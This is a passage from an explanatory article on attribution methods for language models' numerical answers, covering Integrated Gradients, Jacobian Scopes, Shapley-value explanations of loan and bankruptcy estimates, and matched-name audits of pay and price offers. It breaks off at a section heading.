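0.25 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.65

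The question's share rises from 0.08 to 0.35, and the two shares again add up to one.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by deleting the highest-scoring sentences of a prompt first and measuring how fast the probability of the original output fell. In all 80 comparisons in their main results, CAGE did better than adding up the direct scores for the prompt. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems to check whether the credit was spread across the sentences that mattered. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, CAGE did better on this test with two of the four models and slightly worse with the other two. These tests score whole sentences, so they give only indirect support for applying CAGE to digits.

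Setting negative scores to zero discards the influence of prompt tokens that made a digit less likely. Rescaling also removes the units, so the shares no longer add up to a change in the payoff. Walker and Ewetz accept both losses because negative values become unstable when the method passes them through many steps.

When the payoff covers the whole number, credit does not need to be passed along. An investigator can keep the earlier digits fixed and attribute each term in the log-probability of "45%" to the prompt, because the term for "4" already includes the anchor's effect on the first digit. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this kind of payoff. It scores a fixed stretch of the response under the original prompt and under a masked one, with the same preceding response tokens in both, and divides the difference among the masked tokens. Passing credit along is more useful when the target is only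 the end of a long response, such as a percentage that follows a page of reasoning.

The log-probability of "45%" doesn't indicate whether the estimate is high or low. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds of HIGH versus LOW as its attribution target, after summing the probabilities of all the token variants of each label. A positive score for a prompt token then means that, under the gradient approximation, the token favoured HIGH. For percentages, an investigator could use the log-odds of an answer above 50% versus below it, or the expected value.

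### The Attribution Contract

The same method can give quite different scores for the same generated digit, depending on choices that researchers often leave unstated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores mean nothing definite until the analyst specifies five things: the score being attributed, what is held fixed, the output being explained, the process that generates it, and the features eligible to receive credit. Holding a token fixed means leaving it in the input at its actual value throughout, so that it has no path from a baseline and gets no score. For a model that writes from left to right, these choices produce at least three questions about "45%":

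| Question | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "5"? | log P("5" given prompt and "4") | nothing | prompt and "4" |
| Which prompt tokens favoured "5", given that "4" came first? | log P("5" given prompt and "4") | "4" | prompt |
| Which prompt tokens favoured "45%"? | log P("45%" given prompt) | the generated tokens | prompt |

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading an answer to the question in the top row as if it were about the prompt alone. Suppose a model includes a false statement in its summary of a document. An attribution over the whole input may assign most of the influence to the preceding words of the summary, but a passage in the document may have led the model to write those words. The document could therefore have contributed to the error even if its attribution scores are low.

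Nguyen measured how much difference the choices make, using a small open model called OLMoE and 120 factual questions. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, always taking the most likely token, and Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token in the answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. On average, counting positive and negative attribution scores alike, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation, much of it to the token that opens the text, which tends to absorb attribution without carrying content.

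Removing the 29% from the chart alone would not make these scores an attribution to the prompt, because the ranking of the prompt tokens changed when Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and recalculated. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 (1 would mean they were identical), and a little under half of the top five tokens were different.

The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen attributed the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token. The rank correlation between attributions was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. A prompt token that raises every logit equally changes the logit but not the log-probability, because the log-probability depends on the token's logit relative to those of its competitors.

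The low correlation between attributions for probability and log-probability is more surprising, since each score always rises with the other. At any point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. That factor is the same for every prompt token, so it can't change their order. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points along a path, and the factor varies from point to point. Using probability as the score gives little weight to parts of the path where the answer has a low probability, while using log-probability counts them fully. A report that some tokens "mattered most" for a percentage is therefore incomplete unless it says which score was used.

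### Why expert routing breaks completeness

In each mixture-of-experts layer of OLMoE, a router scores a set of small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real embeddings, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump.

Integrated Gradients can miss part of a change in output when the function has a jump. Suppose the output is 2x for x below 0.5 and 2x + 3 from there on. The output rises by 5 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient is 2 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a total of 2 and misses the other 3. Using more points does not help, because the gradient on either side does not depend on the jump's size.

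To test whether routing causes the gap, Nguyen ran 60 of the questions in two ways. In one, the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, it kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, though their weights could still vary. The table shows the median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the payoff, as a percentage of that change.

| Points on the path | Experts chosen afresh | Experts kept fixed |
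|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 20 points and experts chosen afresh, the gap was 56%, so it rose and then fell as Nguyen added points. Fixing the experts reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved in broadly the same way in trials. But fixing the experts also changes what the scores explain, because the real model would not use those experts for the baseline.

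Despite the gap, the original rankings were useful. Nguyen removed the highest-ranked tokens first and compared the fall in the score with the fall under random orders. The attribution did better than random for 91% of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which starts without the tokens and restores the highest-ranked ones first, it did better for 78%. These tests depend only on the order of the tokens, so an attribution can miss a large part of the total and still do well if it ranks the important tokens near the top. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with performance on the two tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

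A random order is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't validate the size of any individual score. These results would support the claim that the anchor mattered more than the background facts, but not that it added eight points to the estimate. Completeness would not guarantee a useful explanation either. Nguyen notes a proof that complete, linear methods can do no better than guessing on some tasks.

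### One backward pass for every token

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, do without a baseline or a path. Just before a model chooses a token, its last layer holds a vector y, the hidden state, which the model multiplies by a fixed set of output weights to get the logits. The Jacobian Jₜ contains the rate at which each component of y changes with each component of the embedding of input token t. Calculating all of it takes a separate backward pass through the network for every component of y. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction v and calculate

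Influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The result is the largest movement of y along v, per unit of change, that a small change in the token's embedding can cause. One backward pass from the single number v · y gives the influence of every input token. The choice of v determines what the influence scores explain:

| Variant | Direction v | What it explains |
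|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | output weights of a chosen token | the logit of that token |
| Fisher Scope | direction in which a small change in y most alters the predicted distribution | the whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | direction of y itself | the model's confidence |

Temperature Scope works because the length of y controls how concentrated the probabilities are. If y doubles in length without changing direction, every logit doubles, and so do the differences between them. Write β for the length of y, and suppose that the logits of the numbers near the peak follow a parabola centred on μ:

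Logit of n = β × [c − b(n − μ)²]

p(n) ∝ exp[−βb(n − μ)²]

Variance = 1 / (2βb)

This is a bell curve. With b = 0.0004 and β = 50, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Doubling β to 100 reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 and leaves the centre at μ.

Liu and colleagues tested the three variants on word prediction and translation, using six small models. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, they compared their best variant with the better of two established methods, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. Their variant did significantly better in 10 combinations, Integrated Gradients did better in one, and the remaining result was inconclusive. Choosing from three variants but only two established methods slightly favours the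 variants, but most of the differences were too clear for this to explain them.

They blame the weaker results of Integrated Gradients on its path. Near the all-zero baseline, gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, and these gradients dominated the total. The 20-point path also required about 20 times as much computation as one of their scores. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to decide how to steer a model's behaviour, found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested, including plain gradients. The two findings come from different tasks, so they don't establish a general ranking. The criticism of the path is also specific to the all-zero baseline. Using the same prompt with 65 replaced by 10 as the baseline would avoid that region.

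### Forecasting a series

Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of comma-separated two-digit numbers and used Temperature Scope to explain its prediction of the next number. Each number from 10 to 99 is a single token in this model, so the model gives every candidate a probability in one step, without using one digit to predict the other.

One of the lists came from the Lorenz system, a simple weather model whose values swing back and forth in similar but never identical patterns. Earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one had high influence scores. When the list ended at a peak, for example, the model drew on the values around previous peaks. The logistic map, another chaotic series, gave the same result. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that language models forecast by finding the closest match in the history and copying what came next.

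They also tried Brownian motion, a random walk whose past patterns don't help to predict the next step. The later values in the list had more influence than the earlier ones. They suggest that the model discounts old values once the series has moved away from them. Adding a steady drift to the Lorenz series also weakened the influence of its early values. But one random series happened to fall sharply at around token 100 and again near the end, and the scores suggested that the model treated the earlier fall as informative. This finding is useful because it shows reliance on a pattern that the experimenters know to be meaningless.

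Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for numerical data and use one Lorenz forecast to show why. The model spread its probability over about 20 neighbouring numbers, including the true next value, 84. Semantic Scope, with 84 as its target, found the inputs that raised the logit of 84 but missed the support for the other plausible values. Fisher Scope covers the entire vocabulary, including words, and gave low scores to early values in the series. Liu and colleagues explain that those values affect the choice between numbers but provide little information about the words. Temperature Scope depends mainly on the most likely tokens, which here were all numbers.

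The argument is sensible, but its evidence is a comparison of charts, since the deletion tests used ordinary text. The argument also assumes that a whole number is one token. In a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, Temperature Scope would explain how sure the model is of the "4" in "45", not how widely its estimates vary.

A bigger limitation for anchoring is that confidence is not the same as the size of the estimate. In the bell-curve formula, β changes the width and leaves μ alone. An anchor could move μ from 28 to 36 without changing the width, and Temperature Scope would have no reason to give it a high score. Liu and colleagues point out that any direction v defines a new thing to explain, so an investigator could choose one that follows the expected value. For numbers that are single tokens, it is

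v = Σ p(n) × (n − expected value) × wₙ

where wₙ stands for the output weights of the number n, and the probabilities are normalised over the candidate numbers. A small movement of y along this direction changes the expected value faster than an equal movement in any other. The length in the influence formula discards the sign, however, so the score would show how strongly the estimate responds to a token but not whether the token raised or lowered it.

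This direction would also fail when a model copies the anchor. If nearly all the probability is on 65, the expected value is close to 65, so the term for 65 is close to zero. The other terms are close to zero because their probabilities are. Then v is close to zero too, and every token in the prompt appears to have no influence, even the anchor. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced single gradients with a path because of the same flat region. Integrated Gradients from the prompt with 10 to the prompt with 65 would still recover the whole shift, as long as the model has no expert routing to interrupt the path.

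## Shapley values for loan and bankruptcy probabilities

Shapley values can be calculated from a model's answers alone, unlike gradients. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used them to explain risk estimates from four small open models. They gave each model one row of a financial table at a time, asked for a probability, and calculated how much each entry in the row contributed to it. They also asked the models whether each feature would have a positive or negative impact, and compared the replies with the calculated contributions.

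### From a table row to a probability

The three tasks were to predict whether a Polish company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence within the next month. Each prompt described the task, listed the names and values of the row's features, and asked only for a probability. The prompts included no solved cases (zero-shot prompting), so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training about things like debt and profit.

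The payoff is the probability the model prints, so a positive score means a feature raised the estimate. This was not true of the log-probabilities in the wheel study. But a printed probability can be too coarse to register small effects. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, when they asked ChatGPT to rate film reviews and state its confidence, then removed single words. If a model prints only multiples of five points, a detail with a one-point effect will usually seem to have no effect and occasionally seem to have a five-point effect.

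The models predicted poorly. ROC-AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the three tasks, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.64, Mistral-7B 0.61, Qwen-2.5-7B 0.55 and Llama-3.2-3B 0.53. Llama and Qwen both scored below 0.45 on licences, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the results as consistently above chance. The Shapley values can still be valid, because they explain the model's answer whether or not it was right.

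AlMarri and colleagues describe their bankruptcy data, which covers 7,027 companies, 271 of them bankrupt, as a test of predictions one year ahead. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Polish Companies Bankruptcy* page, that file records each company's status after five years. If the prompt asked about one year, the models' predictions were scored against outcomes for the wrong period. That would affect their measured accuracy but not their Shapley values, which don't use the outcome labels.

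### Filling the gaps with borrowed values

The permutation estimator in the SHAP library replaces a hidden value with one from a background row, so each prompt still lists every feature, whereas removing a field in the wheel study left a gap in the prompt. AlMarri and colleagues grouped each dataset into five clusters and used the cluster centres as background rows.

In this invented example, a loan applicant has an interest rate of 20%, a debt-to-income ratio of 30% and an income of $40,000, while the background row has 12%, 15% and $70,000. The estimator starts from the background row, swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how the model's answer changes after each swap. Then it starts again and swaps them in the opposite order.

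| Pass | Interest rate | Debt ratio | Income | Stated chance of repayment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 15% | $70,000 | 85% | – |
| Forward | 20% | 15% | $70,000 | 77% | interest rate −8 |
| Forward | 20% | 30% | $70,000 | 67% | debt ratio −10 |
| Forward | 20% | 30% | $40,000 | 64% | income −3 |
| Reverse | 12% | 15% | $40,000 | 82% | income −3 |
| Reverse | 12% | 30% | $40,000 | 78% | debt ratio −4 |
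| Reverse | 20% | 30% | $40,000 | 64% | interest rate −14 |

Averaging the two passes gives −11 points for the interest rate, −7 for the debt ratio and −3 for income. These add up to −21, the difference between the applicant's 64% and the background row's 85%. A high interest rate and a high debt ratio together lower the estimate by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and averaging splits those 6 points equally between them.

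The estimator repeats this with every background row and with several random orders, then averages the results. One order and its reverse are enough if features interact only in pairs, according to the SHAP documentation, but more complex interactions require more orders. AlMarri and colleagues used four, which may leave noise in the individual values. SHAP's tutorial *Permutation explainer* notes that even approximate values add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so this noise can't be detected from the total.

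AlMarri and colleagues estimate the cost as

Calls = instances × permutations × (features + 1) × background draws

where the "+ 1" counts the starting prompt. For one loan with 21 features, that is 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls, and for the 250 loans they explained it is 110,000. Scoring every subset of 21 features would take over two million prompts for each background row of a single loan. Their total for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, about 1.32 million calls, applies the loan figure throughout.

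The formula includes only the forward pass. According to SHAP's documentation, each permutation takes 2 × (features + 1) evaluations per background row, minus any the library can skip because the real and background values are the same. That makes up to 880 calls for one loan and 220,000 for 250, each of which would cost money with a commercial model. The higher count also reduces the saving that AlMarri and colleagues claim over KernelExplainer, another estimator in the library, from a factor of about five to about two and a half.

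### Asking the models about the same features

To compare Shapley values with self-explanations, AlMarri and colleagues gave each feature a single direction, based on the correlation between the feature's values and its Shapley values across the 250 explained rows. They classed a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the task and the name of one feature and asked whether the feature's impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. Another version of the prompt also asked for a brief rationale.

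The comparison covered only numerical features, 12 to 20 per dataset. In each cell, the figure before the arrow comes from the plain prompt and the figure after it from the prompt that asked for a rationale.

| Model | Bankruptcy: matches out of 20 | Loans: matches out of 12 | Licences: matches out of 15 | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 → 13 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 50.0% → 57.2% |
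| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 → 6 | 5 → 7 | 9 → 8 | 45.6% → 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 → 4 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 28.9% → 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 → 6 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 25.0% → 29.4% |

A model that picked one of the three answers at random would be right for about 16 of the 47 features (33%). With a rationale, Gemma matched on 27, which is well above chance and four more than without one. Llama matched on 21, Mistral on 16 and Qwen on 14, all of which could plausibly be chance. AlMarri and colleagues call the benefit of asking for a rationale moderate but consistent, but agreement rose in only seven of the twelve combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

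Even Gemma's result may be partly due to the 33% baseline, which assumes that a guesser uses all three answers equally. Suppose that 90% of features have a positive or negative direction, split evenly. A model that picks randomly between "positive" and "negative", and never answers "neutral", will then match 45% of the time. AlMarri and colleagues recommend statistics that correct for this, such as Cohen's kappa, but report only percentages.

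The directions from SHAP are also uncertain. With 250 rows, a feature that has no real relationship with its Shapley values still has about a one-in-nine chance of a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction. Extreme values can also distort the correlation. One of the bankruptcy features, operating profit divided by financial expenses, ranges from −12 to more than 4,000 even without the top and bottom 1% of companies, so a few companies could determine its direction.

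The word "positive" is a more serious problem. A feature with a positive impact on a bankruptcy classification could be one that raises the probability of bankruptcy, one that is good for the company, or one that helps the classifier. The prompt names bankruptcy as the positive class, but a small model could easily answer "positive" for profit because profit is good. The two examples that AlMarri and colleagues illustrate would fit this reading. Qwen and Mistral each answered "positive" for their most important bankruptcy feature, while its Shapley values fell steeply as the feature rose.

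In the loan task, the positive class is repayment, so "good for the borrower" and "raises the probability" usually mean the same thing. With a rationale, agreement across the four models was 52% for loans, 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. Loan features are also easier to understand than accounting ratios, so the wording may not be the cause of the higher agreement. Asking whether a higher value would raise or lower the estimate would have settled whether it was.

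The self-explanations and Shapley values also describe different things. The self-explanation prompt concerns a feature in general, whereas Shapley values explain the estimates for particular companies. Large debts might raise the estimate for a struggling company and barely change it for a profitable one. The prompt is also about the classification task rather than the model's own answers, so the reply may describe what the model has learned about bankruptcy in the world. In that case, a mismatch means that the model's predictions are inconsistent with its general knowledge, not that it misreported its reasons.

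The results do support the narrower conclusion that asking one of these models for a feature's direction is no substitute for measuring it. The stated and measured directions often differed, even for the three features that mattered most to a model. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) found a similar problem with rankings, which don't depend on the meaning of "positive". It compared models' stated rankings of the features they relied on with rankings based on how much their predictions changed when each feature was left out. The correlation between the two was −0.54 for Mistral-7B and −0.34 for a small Llama 3 model.

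Neither result shows that self-explanations are useless in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help predict a model's behaviour. It also found that the rate of misleading explanations varied by feature. In income predictions, the rate was higher for education level but not for race, sex or age.

Low agreement between a model's self-explanation and another method doesn't show which of them is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's own scores for the words in a review agreed poorly with those from two established removal methods. Yet the self-explanations did about as well as those methods in tests that removed the highest-scoring words.

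### Impossible companies

Shapley values can mislead when features depend on each other, as many in these tables do. Two of the bankruptcy features are

(current assets − inventory) / short-term liabilities

(current assets − inventory − receivables) / short-term liabilities

The lower ratio can't exceed the upper one, because it is the same ratio with receivables, the money that customers owe, left out. Suppose a company has an upper ratio of 1.5 and a lower ratio of 1.2, and the background row has an upper ratio of 0.8. Hiding only the upper ratio produces a company with ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, which would require negative receivables.

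The other datasets have the same problem. A loan of $10,000 at 12% over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If the estimator changes the amount to $20,000 and keeps the other values, the instalments total less than the sum borrowed. In the licence data, an employee's longest job can be shorter than their shortest one. The Shapley values average the models' outputs for these impossible rows with their outputs for realistic ones, as with the broken sentences in the wheel study.

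One remedy is to hide related features together. SHAP's tutorial *Permutation explainer* does this by clustering features that carry similar information, and notes that this can make the altered rows more realistic. The explanations barely changed in its example, but the model there was tree-based and had no background knowledge that a contradictory row could conflict with.

*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) removes a feature's name and value from the prompt. It uses the probabilities of answer tokens such as "Yes" and "No" instead of a printed number, which solves the problem of coarse answers but requires access to those probabilities. It measures how similar the model's answer probabilities with some features missing are to those with all features present, so the scores show how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the estimate. Despite the method's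 name, the scores are closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values, because they compare the average similarity with and without a feature over mostly random subsets.

Related features also complicate comparisons between models. AlMarri and colleagues compared the language models with LightGBM, a conventional model that combines many decision trees and learns from labelled rows. On average, the language models and LightGBM agreed on the direction of 55% of bankruptcy features, 60% of loan features and 58% of licence features, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their rankings of the features were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences.

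LightGBM learned from the outcomes in the dataset and the language models were given none of them, so correct explanations of the two could well differ. A difference from LightGBM's explanation is therefore not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

Two months earlier, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had made a more detailed comparison on loans in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They trained LightGBM on 80% of about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub and tested it against three language models with no training on the task. LightGBM had a ROC-AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. The table shows the SHAP importance of five features.

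| Feature | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Sub-grade | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| Interest rate | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Annual income | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Term | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.023 |

All four models depend most on the same credit rating, but they use different versions of it. Grade is the most important feature for all three language models. For LightGBM, sub-grade is the most important and grade is last among the ten features reported, but a sub-grade such as "B3" already includes the grade "B". The models do differ on the loan's term, which is the third most important feature for LightGBM and has almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen.

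A higher interest rate raised the estimated chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in all three language models. The language models' result is the intuitive one, since lenders charge risky borrowers more, although AlMarri and colleagues suggest in the credit-risk study that these models may be departing from the logic of classical models. The overlap between sub-grade and interest rate may explain the difference. In LightGBM, sub-grade may already account for most of the risk, so the interest rate corrects for what remains.

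This study also asked the language models, in clearer words, whether each feature would affect the loan application positively, negatively or not at all. For sub-grade and the debt-to-income ratio, the two features the study examines in detail, the replies matched the Shapley values in five of six cases. The exception was Gemma, which answered that the debt ratio had a negative effect even though its Shapley values suggested that high ratios raised the estimate.

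An anchor would be easier to test than most of these features, because a random reference number is compatible with any application. A positive correlation between the number and its Shapley values would indicate anchoring. Neither study included such a number.

### Do feature names mislead the models?

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models' self-explanations depend on words in the feature names, such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities", while the Shapley values capture relationships specific to the dataset. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

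The claim about self-explanations is true almost by design, because their prompt contains a feature's name and no data. But the prediction prompts contain no labelled rows either, so the models couldn't have learned the dataset's relationships from them. Both kinds of answer depend on what the model associates with the names. The suggestion doesn't explain why the same name would lead to opposite directions in the self-explanation and the predictions.

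Neutral labels would also remove information that the predictions need. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. When the models saw no solved examples, the median R² was −0.335 with variable names and −13.4 without them. When they saw five examples, names improved predictions in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset, and attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all the benefit.

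Ma and colleagues also tested whether names determine the direction of a relationship. One task was to predict how far a beam would bend, which depends much more on its depth than its width. In all five examples the depth and width were equal, so only the names distinguished them. Across 25 tasks of this kind, swapping the two names reversed the predicted relationship in 69% of 2,500 paired tests. A name can therefore control a model's predictions as well as its self-explanations.

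Variable names misled the models when the names conflicted with the data. Ma and colleagues scored predictions on a scale from +1 (following the relationship in the original formula) to −1 (following the reverse). When all five examples showed the reverse relationship, the median score was −0.86 without names but only −0.24 with names that suggested the original relationship. A bankruptcy model could make the same mistake with a ratio that behaves unexpectedly in Polish companies. AlMarri and colleagues don't show that their features behaved this way, and they couldn't establish it from a mismatch between a model's self-explanations and its predictions.

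The results of changing the names are hard to interpret, because wrong names can hurt performance even when the correct ones don't help. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) reanalysed TabLLM, a language model that learns to classify table rows from labelled examples. On a credit dataset, the correct names gave a ROC-AUC 0.066 higher than permuted names but 0.003 lower than neutral labels in the same format, so the whole gap between correct and permuted names came from the damage that the permuted names caused. Over nine datasets, however, the correct names did help, by an average of 0.088.

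A more informative test of the bankruptcy models would reword each feature name without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "profit" with "revenue minus costs". If the self-explanations then changed direction and the Shapley values did not, that would be good evidence that particular words distort the models' self-explanations.

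## Changing a name and comparing the dollar amounts

SHAP needs hundreds of calls to explain one loan because it scores every feature. To test a single detail, such as a person's name, an investigator can change only that detail and compare the average answers. This design, called a matched-prompt audit, comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. With a language model, the investigator writes one prompt that asks for an amount, inserts names that people associate with different groups, and sends each version many times.

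In attribution terms, the name is the feature and the expected value of the answer, in dollars, is the payoff. Replacing the name with another keeps every prompt in complete English, unlike the broken sentences in the wheel study. The calculation uses only the printed amounts, so text access is enough.

### The gap and its standard error

Suppose each group has J names and the model answers R times for each name. The estimate is the difference between the two group averages:

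Gap = average answer for group A − average answer for group B

Standard error = √[(s_A² + s_B²) / J]

Here s_A is the standard deviation of the J name averages in group A, and s_B is the same for group B. Each s² has two parts, the true variance between names and the variance of repeated answers divided by R.

Suppose the true average dollar amount varies across names with a standard deviation of $30, and repeated answers for the same name vary with a standard deviation of $160. With 20 names per group and 100 answers per name, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages is about $10.80. Treating all 2,000 answers per group as independent would give $5.10, which is too small for a claim about names in general. Asking 10,000 times per name would only reduce the correct figure to $9.50, so adding names helps more than adding answers per name.

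Leaving details out of the prompt adds noise. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), which tests salary advice, sets every job in Denver in 2024 to limit outliers. A model may also refuse more often for some names, and dropping those refusals would make the groups less comparable.

### Offers for bicycles, cars and houses

Earlier audits of language models mostly collected text or yes-or-no decisions. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025, first released in 2024) asked models for numbers, which can reveal smaller differences. Their five scenarios were buying something from a named person, making a job offer, and predicting a chess match, an election or an athlete's ranking. The scenarios had 14 variations, such as buying a bicycle, a car or a house.

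Each variation came in three versions. The first gave almost no detail, the second added a description, and the third also added a relevant number, such as the car's Kelley Blue Book value. The main experiment collected 100 GPT-4 responses for each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names, or 168,000 in total.

The table shows the average first offer that GPT-4 recommended to a buyer. In each cell, the first figure is for sellers with names associated with Black people, and the second is for sellers with names associated with white people. A lower offer is worse for the seller.

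| Item | Little detail | Description | Description and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

The bicycle gap was larger between subgroups, with $61 for Black women's names and $226 for white men's. Adding a description nearly eliminated the gaps for bicycles and cars but produced one of almost $27,000 for houses. Some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

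Racial gaps in job offers were less consistent. When the prompt gave little detail, software developers with Black-associated names got offers $1,340 higher than those with white-associated names. When the prompt included a description, lawyers with male names got offers $5,235 higher than those with female names.

The intervals that Salinas and colleagues publish for house prices match a calculation that treats all the answers as independent, so they overstate the certainty about names in general. But the researchers also plotted each name's average across the scenarios, excluding sports, and found lower results for Black-associated and female names as groups, so a few unusual names don't explain the overall pattern.

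### When the prompt supplies a number

Salinas and colleagues conclude that adding a relevant number to the description removes the disparities in most scenarios. The table shows how the answers changed when they added it, averaged over all the names. A positive gap means more money for men.

| Prompt | Number supplied | Average answer, before → after | Men minus women, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
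| Bicycle | $500 | $340 → $394 | $11 → $2 |
| Car | $15,000 | $8,187 → $12,388 | $182 → −$42 |
| House | $500,000 | $289,119 → $449,544 | −$11,167 → $37 |
| Security guard | $42,397 | $28,339 → $44,043 | $251 → −$198 |
| Software developer | $105,000 | $69,565 → $109,953 | $895 → −$76 |
| Lawyer | $128,000 | $68,283 → $129,292 | $5,235 → −$605 |

The new answers follow the supplied numbers closely. House offers averaged 90% of the listed value, and salary offers were 1% to 5% above the candidate's previous salary. The number supplied for lawyers nearly doubled the average offer, a far bigger change than the gap it removed.

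Anchoring would produce this pattern. Suppose the model's answer is a weighted average of a figure based on the supplied number and its own estimate, which depends on the name. If w is the weight on the supplied number, then

New gap = (1 − w) × old gap

With w = 0.9, a $5,000 gap shrinks to $500. The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the number, so a wrong number with the same weight would shrink the gap just as much. So the narrower gap is not evidence that the model has become better at judging the person or the item.

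Two of the other scenarios show how differently a number can work. In the chess prompt, the named player had a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600. The standard Elo formula for a 200-point advantage gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

GPT-4's average was 0.76 for every group. The ratings determine a sensible answer here, so ignoring the name is correct. The sports prompts included a statement that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th. GPT-4 put every athlete in all four sports at 45th, the midpoint. The gap disappeared because the model gave every player the same rank, regardless of ability.

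Adding a number to the prompt can also widen a gap or create one. For cars, adding the value increased GPT-4's racial gap from $24 to $146. Mistral Large's racial gap for houses rose from $1,425 to $6,140. In the city council election, GPT-4 gave both racial groups an average 43% chance of winning. When the prompt mentioned that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages became 45% for Black-associated names and 52% for white-associated ones. Campaign funds don't translate directly into a probability, so the name could still affect how the model interpreted them. The prompt also banned the answer 50, which may have turned a slight preference into a larger gap by pushing answers to either side of 50.

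Each variation supplied only one number, so the study can't distinguish anchoring from useful evidence. It would help to pair every name with several stated values for the bicycle, such as $300, $500 and $1,000, and measure how strongly the offers follow the value and whether the gap between names stays closed.

Even a useful number can carry an existing disparity into the model's answer. The hiring prompts gave every candidate the same previous salary, but real candidates' salaries differ. If a model offers everyone 5% more than they earned before, a woman who earned $90,000 gets $94,500 and a man who earned $105,000 gets $110,250. A matched-prompt audit would miss this gap because it would give both candidates the same previous salary.

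### Do the pay gaps persist?

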